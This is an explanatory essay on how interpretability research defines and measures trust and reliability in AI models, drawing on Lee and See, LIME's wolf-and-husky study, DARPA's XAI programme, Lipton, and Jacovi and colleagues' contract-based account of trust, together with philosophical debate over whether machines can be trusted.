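# Trust and reliability as goals of model interpretability: how they are defined and measured

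## What do interpretability, trust and reliability mean, and how were they joined?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to make a model's workings or outputs understandable to people. Researchers do it to find bugs, to check for discrimination, or to learn how a model is able to write essays. Another reason, which recurs in papers and grant calls, is that interpretability will make AI models trustworthy or help people trust them. Research could make a model trustworthy without leading people to trust it, or lead people to trust a model that isn't trustworthy.

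It also matters who reads the explanation. A patient who gets a diagnosis from an app has little to check it against. A radiologist looking at a scan that software has flagged is judging a single decision and can draw on her own expertise. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about thousands of decisions, most of which the model hasn't made yet. Writers on the subject use the word "trust" in all three cases.

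### Models and the ways of explaining them

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a patient's record, a photograph or a sentence, and produces an output. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the desired answers. Nobody writes the rules that turn inputs into outputs. The parameters, of which a large language model has billions, aren't labelled with what they do. A developer can inspect every one and still not know why the model classified a photograph as "wolf". Researchers call such a model a black box, even though the developer can see its contents.

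Explanations come in several kinds. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates one with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record, and the same example can also illustrate most of the others.

- A feature attribution ranks the parts of the input by how much each one pushed the output up or down. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For a photograph, the attribution usually takes the form of a heat map over the image.
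- An explanation by similar cases puts earlier patients from the training data next to this one and leaves the doctor to judge how good the match is.
- A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Had the patient reported no headache, the model would have predicted a cold.
- Some models need no separate explanation, because their builders kept them small enough to read: a short list of if-then rules, a shallow decision tree, a points score with five or ten entries.
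- Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internals. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable (a guitar's fretboard, text in French), and for circuits, which are connected features that together carry out some step of the computation.
- A language model can also produce written reasoning, in ordinary sentences, alongside its answer. Nothing is easier to read. Whether the sentences match the computation behind the answer is another matter.

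Attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning they are made for a finished model that was not designed to be readable.

No format is readable for everybody. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is the standard example of a simple model, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that readers cannot follow one when hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute. They add that a machine-learning practitioner may understand a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which probabilities depend on which), while a layperson would want a handful of weighted words.

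An explanation can also be easy to read but wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the answer the model had to predict, so a model could score well by using the ID. For such a model, a faithful attribution would rank the ID first, while an unfaithful one might rank sneezing and headache first, which the doctor would find plausible because she uses those symptoms herself.

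### Trust and reliance, trustworthiness and reliability

Engineers and psychologists studied trust in machines such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers well before neural networks became a concern. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain of the outcome and vulnerable to it. For an AI model, trust is then a willingness to depend on the model when its failure could harm her, and the term does not apply when nothing is at stake.

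Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See organize these definitions using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so a person relies on a model when she acts on its output, whether or not she trusts it.

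Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the system tend to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to use the automation. A log showing that users accepted nine out of ten recommendations therefore records how much they relied on the system, but we can't tell from it how much they trusted the system.

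Trustworthiness and reliability are properties of the model. A model is trustworthy if it does what people depend on it to do. Reliability is narrower and has a standard engineering definition. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under this definition, a product is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure", for a stated period and under stated conditions.

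The definition doesn't specify the requirement, the conditions or the period, so whoever applies it has to. For a model that reads chest scans, a hospital would have to state the maximum share of tumours the model may miss, for example, as well as which patients and scanners this covers and for how long. The same model could then be reliable for adults but unreliable for children. The definition also doesn't mention understanding, so a hospital could establish whether the model meets the requirement without anyone knowing how it works.

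NIST keeps the two apart in its list of what makes an AI system trustworthy. The list has seven entries:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Valid and reliable" is a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and NIST draws it as the base on which the other characteristics stand. "Explainable and interpretable" is one of the things on top. The agency counts an accurate but opaque system as undesirable, and an inaccurate but transparent one as undesirable too, so on its view neither quality can stand in for the other. (NIST also separates explainability, which concerns how a system reached a decision, from interpretability, which concerns why and what the decision means to the user. "Interpretability" here covers both.)

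NIST gives two reasons for including the explainability entry. The first is that developers can debug and monitor an explainable system more easily, so interpretability can improve reliability by helping them make repairs. The second, which NIST labels as an assumption, is that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. That may well be true, but improving people's perceptions does not change how often a model fails. The parent document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is now under revision. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change. The instruction does not mention reliability or interpretability.

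### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

If trust is in the person and trustworthiness is in the machine, a person can trust a machine more or less than is warranted. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the results misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without considering the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever tasks remain. Abuse makes both misuse and disuse more likely, so a person who trusts a machine too much or too little is not always at fault.

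False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the other hours. Over a thousand hours it sounds about eleven times, and ten of those alarms are false. The crew will learn to ignore the alarm even though it is right in 99 hours out of 100.

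Lee and See open with two accidents in which people failed to take over from automation. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They contrast these accidents with the case of some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost any benefits the controllers offered.

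All these people lacked calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust separates different levels of capability. An engineer who trusts a controller that fails weekly about as much as one that fails yearly has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right component at the right moment. For example, a pilot might trust an autopilot in level flight but not in a storm.

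Specificity is the hardest of these to achieve with AI. If a model is right nine times in ten, a user who believes that is well calibrated on average but may still follow the model on every error. For each decision, she needs appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A designer who follows it will sometimes want users to trust a system less. Lee and See also divide the information that trust can rest on into three kinds, and they recommend showing users all three. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it operates, and purpose is why its designers built it. Most interpretability research supplies process information, while a test score is performance information. It is hard to say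 how much process information adds once a person has plenty of performance information, and Lee and See do not settle the question.

They warn that things with no obvious link to capability can affect trust. In the studies they review, people found a research article more credible when it came with a formal photograph of its author, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. An image explanation is also a detailed picture, so the second finding is a reason to be cautious about counting a rise in trust as a success.

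Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation from what they call trustable automation, whose capabilities people can judge well enough to rely on it correctly. High performance sometimes requires complex algorithms that are hard to understand. They suggest that in such cases a simpler, less capable system could perform better overall because its operators would know when not to rely on it, and they list this trade-off as a subject for research.

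### LIME, the wolves and the huskies

Machine-learning researchers began using the term "trust" in earnest around 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues put the word in their paper's title and warned at the start that people who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), became a standard way to produce feature attributions. It treats the model as a black box and requires only the ability to run it.

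The idea is that a complicated function can look simple in the neighbourhood of one point, much as a curve looks straight from close up. To explain one prediction, LIME first divides the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes thousands of damaged copies with random pieces missing (for images, greyed out), runs each copy through the model and records the output. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the original. The weights of the small model are the explanation. In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is the small model $g$ that makes this sum as low as possible:

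$$\Omega(g)+\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)$$

where $f$ is the model under study and $g$ ranges over a family of simple models, in this case linear ones. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to $K$ pieces and to infinity beyond that, so a reader never faces more than $K$ words or patches. The other term is the error of the imitation:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

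Here $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is the list of pieces still present in it, and $D$ is the copy's distance from the original. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $D$ grows, at a rate controlled by the width $\sigma$. This makes the explanation local, so a piece that matters a great deal for this photograph may not matter for the next.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases where this can fail. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of image patches can express the reason, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model is sharply non-linear even close to the input, a linear approximation may be unfaithful however carefully it is fitted.

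"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A doctor with one patient needs the first kind of trust, and a developer about to release a model needs the second. A single explanation is too little to establish trust in a model, so the paper adds SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a small set of examples whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the dataset, with little repetition. The paper doesn't define "enough" or "reasonably", and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton criticized that kind of vagueness in the field's discussion of trust the same year.

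Ribeiro and colleagues' strongest case for looking beyond accuracy was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A second classifier, trained on data with many such words removed, scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6 per cent. On religious and atheist web pages gathered elsewhere, however, it scored 69.0 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for the first. The researchers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, explanations from both classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. Most chose the second, even though it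 had the lower held-out score. The workers also did well with a simpler explanation method used as a baseline, but they did better with LIME.

In a smaller but better-remembered experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers recruited 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, and showed each of them ten predictions. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart.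 They then saw the same images with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had driven each prediction, and answered the same questions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment is a very good demonstration, since most of the students had missed the snow and the patches made it obvious. But it is weak evidence about trust. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call the sample small, and they report no comparison group that took a second look without explanations, so some of the change could have come from simply thinking twice about ten pictures. The classifier was also deliberately bad, so distrust was the right answer for everyone, and a display that made people suspicious of any model would have produced the same fall from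 ten trusting students to three. To show that explanations calibrate trust, the study would also have needed a good classifier that the students kept trusting after they saw its explanations. The students also resembled developers more than users, because they knew what a spurious correlation was and could recognise one on sight.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the wolf example to argue for lowering trust, but elsewhere in the same paper they use explanations to raise it. When Google's Inception network, an image classifier, mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard. They commented that this kind of explanation enhances trust even when the top prediction is wrong, because it shows that the model is not behaving unreasonably. They also cite one study from the research on trust in automation, for the observation that explanations can increase people's acceptance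 of automated systems. So the case for explanation included both winning acceptance and exposing bad models from the start, and both were discussed as trust.

### "Appropriately trust"

The same year, the word appeared in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted machine-learning techniques that would enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021.

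*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning, the programme manager, and Aha, describes the programme's design as of 2019. The explanations are meant for end users who depend on the system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. Gunning and Aha start from an apparent tension between performance and explainability, in that the models that perform best are often the hardest to explain. They illustrate this with a graph they describe as notional, which does not plot measured data. Eleven teams worked on ways round the tension. Some modified neural networks to make their internal features easier to explain, and others built models with a readable structure. A third strategy, for which Gunning and Aha give LIME as the example, was to experiment on a finished black box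 and infer an approximate model of it.

The word "appropriately" in DARPA's sentence, like Lee and See's advice to designers, limits the goal to trust that the system deserves. It is easily left out. The website of XAITK, a software toolkit that came out of the programme, gives the goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that led people to trust every output would meet the "trust" part of that goal.

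DARPA planned to measure how explanations affected users. Gunning and Aha insist that how effective an explanation is depends on how it helps a human user, so testing it requires experiments on people. The teams were to compare users who got full explanations, partial ones or none, along with users of a conventional system that could not explain itself. The evaluation framework covered users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance, ability to correct the system's errors, and trust. It had five items for understanding, including whether users could predict what the system would do next, but only one for trust, "Appropriate future use and trust", which combines a behaviour (use) and an attitude (trust) in a single measure.

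## Is trust clear enough to be a research goal?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for presenting interpretability as a prerequisite for trust without saying what trust was. He argued that people ask for interpretability because they care about something that a model's score leaves out. Scoring a model takes only its predictions and the right answers, and some people still want an explanation after seeing the score. Lipton considered what they might mean when they call this missing element trust, and the possible meanings have quite different consequences for interpretability research.

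### What "trust" could mean

In its simplest sense, trust in a model is confidence that it will perform well. Lipton points out that if trust means only this, a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability has no purpose. A hospital could then show that its model is trustworthy just by publishing the error rate.

Trust might also be a feeling. A person may be more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. By this definition, a researcher succeeds by making people comfortable, which a false explanation can do as well as a true one. Lipton warns that researchers who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He thinks people already give each other such explanations, and notes that in university admissions, praise for an applicant's "leadership"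 or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

In a more demanding sense, trust is confidence that a model will do well at what people want it to achieve, even when that differs from its training target. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help a police force decide where to send officers. The force might trust the model's predictions to be accurate, but not trust it to account for racial bias in the training data or for its own effect in sending ever more officers to the same neighbourhoods. Credit scores have a related problem. A borrower can raise her score by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before, which improves her debt ratio but doesn't make her any better able to repay.

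Interpretability is useful here because someone who can see that a model relies on the debt ratio can foresee that borrowers will exploit it. But she doesn't need the word "trust" to describe what she is checking, which is whether the model depends on something that will stop being informative once people act on it. The company behind the FICO credit score chose a simple type of model partly because it was interpretable, and borrowers manipulate the score anyway.

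Lipton's remaining reading of trust concerns control. A person might trust a model in the sense that she is comfortable letting it decide without her. She should then care about which cases it gets right, as well as how many. Suppose a radiologist answers yes or no on 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. Models A and B also get 900 right, but A is wrong on the same 100 scans as she is, while B is wrong on 100 scans that she gets right.

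| Number of scans | Radiologist | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | right | right | right |
| 100 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | right | wrong |

Since the answers are yes or no, A gives the same answer as the radiologist every time. The hospital loses nothing by giving A the job, and would gain nothing by having her supervise it. If B took over, the total would also stay at 900, so it would not show that the hospital had lost the chance to combine B's answers with the radiologist's. They disagree on 200 scans, and one of them is right on each. If she always sided with herself, or always with B, she would get 900 scans right. If she could tell who was right in 70 per cent of the disagreements, she would get 940, and if she could always tell, all 1,000.

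So the model she can safely hand over to is useless as a second opinion, while the one she should monitor could be a very good adviser. Asking "Do you trust this model?" can't separate the two. An explanation could be useful only with B, where it could help her settle disagreements. The hospital can find out which model it has without an explanation, by comparing the two lists of errors.

### Doctors who won't accept the model

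Another unstated motive behind appeals to trust is getting people to accept models. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, opens with an invented speech that his audience would have recognised. In it, a researcher whose model gives the right answer complains that no doctor will accept a cancer diagnosis from a neural network, and concludes that the field must build interpretable models.

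Lipton finds the discomfort reasonable but doesn't think a field can be built on it. He wants to know what exactly the doctor won't accept, what she wants in its place, whether that is reasonable, and whether anyone can supply it. Few researchers, he writes, had bothered to ask. Some demands are beyond any explanation method. If borrowers insist that whatever decides on their loans must understand what a loan is, then explaining the model to them won't help, because it has no such understanding to show. (He is just as impatient with people who dismiss the whole enterprise on the ground that humans can't explain their decisions either. None of them, he says, has stopped asking other people for explanations.)

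Lipton had argued the year before that the short-term goal of winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care. If a transparent model detects 90 of every 100 cancers and an opaque one detects 95, a hospital that chooses the transparent model to win its doctors' trust will miss five more cancers in every 100.

Trust was still vaguely defined in 2023. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that they mentioned trust most often alongside transparency and explainability, and usually assumed these would "build trust". Any evidence they gave was unclear about when this happens or for whom, and they rarely examined whether the explanations were accurate. *Contextual Trust* (2023) observes that researchers pursue explainability and transparency as intermediate goals because trust itself is hard to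 formalise. It questions how anyone can claim that these goals guarantee trust without knowing what trust is.

### Trust that a contract will hold

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to supply the missing definition of trust. They start from a common account of trust between people, in which one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her best interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. They keep the vulnerability and add that the purpose of trust is to anticipate how the trusted party will behave when the outcome is uncertain.

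Vulnerability requires an outcome that the user doesn't want and thinks could happen. For a loan officer who uses a model's credit scores, that outcome might be a default; for the applicant, it is being refused a loan she deserved or charged a higher interest rate on it. Without such a risk there is no trust to study, which rules out some of the field's evidence. Jacovi and colleagues argue that when an experimenter asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, the answers measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues also sorted seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, by how much effort each task takes and how much harm an error could do. They found the question of trust meaningful for only two or three of the datasets, including one where the task is to decide whether a clinical trial report shows that a treatment had an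 effect.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct has little to do with its general performance, and means that the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They illustrate what a user might anticipate with a yes-or-no model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Suppose it scores 500 salaried applicants and 500 self-employed ones, and is right for 90 per cent of the salaried and 10 per cent of the self-employed. That makes 450 plus 50 right answers, or 500 in 1,000. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't change the model's accuracy, but the loan officer now knows to follow the model for salaried applicants.

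People may trust a model to do more than give correct answers. Jacovi and colleagues call any behaviour that a model is supposed to uphold a "contract", whether or not it is written down. They take this idea from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, and they hold that all trust in AI is trust in some contract. Their other examples, from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, include protecting privacy, avoiding unfair bias and having a fallback plan. Each contract also applies to a particular context, so a medical model may uphold one for patients like those in its training data but break it for patients with rarer features.

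The definitions then run as follows, for a person H, a model M and a contract C:

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if she perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H distrusts M to C if she perceives M as not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept the vulnerability.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing M's ability to maintain C would change her trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.

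Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who believes a model's predictions because its interface looks good. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But if somebody secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even when the model is excellent. The definition also suggests an experiment, in which a researcher alters the model's quality and checks whether people's trust changes with it.

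Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning (intrinsic trust) or from its behaviour (extrinsic trust). Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the model actually reached its output, and that this process match her own ideas of how it should be reached. She might think, for instance, that the number of commas in a text should not affect the answer. Patients have extrinsic trust in a doctor when they trust her because of her record of correct diagnoses. With a model, the user may rely on its record in use or its results on a test set, and a non-expert may also rely on an expert's opinion of it. In each case the user also needs grounds to trust the evaluation, because a test on cases unlike hers is weak evidence of how the model will perform on her own.

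Intrinsic trust seems better suited to experts, such as radiologists, than to laypeople, such as their patients. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that explanation is uniquely able to give general users intrinsic trust, since tests and expert opinions are extrinsic sources of trust. But they also say that a layperson gains no intrinsic trust from a small decision tree built for a specialist task, because even though the tree is easy to read, the layperson doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like.

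### One model with two contracts

Whether a model is trustworthy depends on what it is trusted to do. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans under two contracts. The first is that no more than 5 per cent of the people it approves will default. The second is that two applicants with the same finances will get the same score wherever they live. Over a year, 4 per cent default, so the model meets the first contract. But it has also learned to give lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, so it breaks the second.

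A loan officer who follows the monthly figures has warranted trust in the default contract, because she would trust the model less if defaults rose to 10 per cent. The equal-treatment contract affects an applicant more. If she trusts the model to treat her fairly because the bank's letter was clear and polite, her trust is unwarranted, since the letter would read the same whether or not the model used her postcode. A faithful feature attribution that ranked the postcode near the top would give her warranted distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues count as a success. The same attribution should barely change the loan officer's trust in the default contract. A researcher who averaged the two women's ratings of their trust in the model would learn very little, because they are trusting it to do different things.

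Trust is a much clearer research goal when it is tied to a contract. The claim that an explanation "raises trust" is close to meaningless, but somebody can check whether the explanation makes applicants less willing to believe that the model ignores their postcode, and does so only when the model uses it.

### Who writes the contract, and what is left to trust?

The bank has an obvious interest in the default contract and less interest in volunteering the other one. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state explicitly which contracts their models maintain, so that users don't assume others. That would help, but developers who write their own contracts can write easy ones. A regulator could write them instead, but would then have to turn a phrase like "avoid unfair bias" into a test. There are several formal measures of fairness, and Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that each captures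 a different aspect of it and that no solution satisfies all of them. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the bank's model keeps the contract.

The European list also includes transparency, which Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out is circular in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. If being explainable is one of the contracts, then explaining a model makes it more trustworthy by definition, which doesn't show whether explanations do any good.

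Lipton thought that people ask for interpretability when they can't state what they want precisely enough to score it, which raises a further difficulty. A lender that can state a contract exactly can often test it directly. Without an exact statement, the lender will struggle to tell whether anyone's trust in the contract is warranted, because checking that involves making the model better or worse at keeping the contract. Explanations seem most useful when the lender can state the contract but may not know what to test. The postcode rule is easy to state, for example, but a tester might not think to look for a combination of inputs that stands in for the postcode, and an explanation could show her where to look. Finding such gaps in testing is worthwhile, but it is a narrower goal than building trust in AI.

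Trust can also be warranted but too high or too low. Jacovi and colleagues say that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated trust", but Ferrario and Loi observe that the causal link that makes trust warranted doesn't justify any particular level of it. Suppose a user believes a model is right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60. Its developers raise the figure to 70, and her estimate rises to 95 in response. Her trust passes the causal test because it responded to the change in the model, but it is still far too high.

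Anticipation also matches trust only loosely. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a user can trust a model whose behaviour she can't anticipate. A user can also anticipate the behaviour of a model she doesn't trust. The loan officer with the coin-like model knows that it is wrong about 90 per cent of self-employed applicants, so she could get good results by reversing its answers for them. She anticipates its behaviour well, but it would be strange to say that she trusts it to be correct.

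Making trust the aim of explanation is also odd when the definition of trust requires risk. If an explanation let a user know for certain whether each output was right, she would no longer risk acting on a wrong one, so by this definition she would no longer trust the model to be right. Similarly, nobody needs to trust a sum that she has just checked. This suggests that the user wanted knowledge all along and settles for trust when she can't get it. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the limits of explanation. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and finds that explanation can fail even between parties with complete knowledge, perfect communication and the same interests. It concludes that people may always need trust in their dealings with AI, which would make trust most necessary where explanations fail.

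### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think machines are not the kind of thing a person can trust. In a 1986 article, Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. A person relies on a stool to hold her weight, but if it collapses and hurts her, it hasn't betrayed her. (Lee and See distinguish the two words differently.) Jacovi and colleagues accept Baier's distinction, but they define AI as automation to which people attribute intent, so that people can still be said to trust it. They agree that AI has no real intent. On their account, a person who stopped thinking of her credit-scoring model as having intentions would no longer trust it but only rely on it, even if she behaved just as before.

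*Caveat usor* (2023) distinguishes "trust enthusiasts" from "trust sceptics". The enthusiasts say that developers should build trustworthy AI and that people should then trust it. The sceptics say that trust is a relationship between persons, so talking about trusting a machine is a kind of category mistake. *Caveat usor* finds each side partly right, and agrees with the sceptics that some forms of trust require feelings, motives or a moral standing that current AI systems lack.

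Another reason for scepticism concerns responsibility. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen describes a position on which AI applications help produce scientific knowledge but can't be held responsible, so scientists can rely on them but not trust them. Another position treats the scientist and the application as a single extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for both.

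Ordinary usage supports the enthusiasts, or at least doesn't support the sceptics. As *Keep Trusting* notes, people say that they trust a scale or rely on a cardiologist, which makes it hard to test anyone's intuitions about AI. Some accounts of trust also don't require the trusted party to have motives. The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* applies one from the philosopher Thi Nguyen, who describes a form of trust as an "unquestioning attitude". A traveller who sets an alarm and goes to sleep without wondering whether it will ring has this attitude to her clock, though she doesn't think it wishes her well. In medicine, Philip Nickel has proposed that to trust an AI is to give it discretionary authority over questions such as diagnosis and treatment. This account, which *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* finds convincing, is close to Lipton's idea of handing over control.

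In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) argues that some prominent objections to speaking of trust in non-agents are not decisive, and that accounts restricted to agents limit people's ability to distrust anything else. Defenders of the sceptical view seldom mention this drawback. For example, someone may distrust a facial recognition system while accepting that it is highly accurate. If she has to call it "unreliable" instead, she will be saying something false, and her actual complaint will go unheard.

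This dispute matters less to interpretability research than one might expect. If the sceptics are right, a heat map cannot produce trust because it cannot give a model motives. Researchers would then have to say that they support well-founded reliance, but most of their experiments could go on as before. Nguyen's view of trust as an unquestioning attitude would be a bigger problem for them. Explanations encourage people to question a model's output, and a person who does so trusts the model less in Nguyen's sense, however good the explanation is. Atf and Lewis also see a tension between explainable AI and genuine trust.

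By 2025 philosophers were arguing about whether trust needs explanation. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but argues that it isn't necessary for the kinds that are appropriate for AI. Ning Fan disagreed, arguing that an opaque system is not an appropriate object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sided with Baron and found the case for trusting unexplainable systems, given sound inductive evidence, stronger than Fan allowed. Many papers justified interpretability research by claiming that people need explanations before they can trust a model. Baron denies this, but explanations may still be useful even if he is right.

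A more recent proposal, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), does not separate trust from reliance. It defines trust as a measure of how efficiently a person relies on an AI's outputs, given the resources she uses to monitor it and what she expects to gain, so any reliance involves some trust. This definition makes trust easier to quantify, but it is hard to apply to a nurse whose hospital requires her to use a triage tool she considers worthless. In everyday terms, she relies on the tool but doesn't trust it at all.

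### Trust as less checking

Ferrario and Loi had already adopted the idea, from earlier philosophers, that to trust someone is to rely on her without checking up on her. What they call paradigmatic trust combines a belief that the system is trustworthy with a low level of monitoring. By this definition, "explainability fosters trust in AI" is true only if explanations justify the belief and the belief causes the person to check less.

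They illustrate this with four doctors. The first has used a diagnostic model many times, has learned its error patterns and has talked to its engineers about how it works. She now rarely checks it, and her trust is justified. The second believes it is trustworthy only under supervision, so she keeps checking. The third, an enthusiast, doesn't check it, because colleagues praised it and it is pleasant to use. The fourth, a newcomer, has no view of it yet and checks everything.

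Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a doctor in checking a model's outputs less. Explanations don't measure how reliable a model is, and tests do that without them. Looking at an explanation doesn't save any checking either, because studying a heat map to see whether an output makes sense is itself a way of checking it. A doctor who checked less merely because the system came with explanations would be trusting it more without justification. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but it is the improved model's test results that justify trusting it.

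Ferrario and Loi find a better role for explanations, which is to justify a patient's trust in the doctor and model together (the "AI-user dyad") rather than the doctor's trust in the model. In their example, a dermatologist and a model disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. She hesitates to overrule the model because she knows it is on average more accurate than doctors of her experience. Then a heat map shows her that the pixels that mattered most to the model lie far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgement. She trusts the model less after checking it more closely, but her patient has better reason to trust the dyad. It follows that the public can trust AI in medicine partly because doctors keep checking it instead of trusting it completely.

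That is a more sensible goal than making doctors trust software, and it fits model B, whose value lay in the disagreements. But it assumes that the heat map is faithful and that doctors can use it to pick out the model's errors. If the heat map is unfaithful, the dermatologist may overrule a correct answer because of a misleading picture. Experiments can test the second assumption, but a philosophical argument can't establish it. Ferrario and Loi also say that explainability matters for the dyad only so far as it improves the detection of errors.

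The patient in this example never sees the heat map. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) similarly divides the purposes of explanation between warranted trust for the people a decision affects and greater autonomy for the people who make it. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) favors working to make both the AI system and the social and technical setting around it worthy of trust.

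### Aiming at trustworthiness instead

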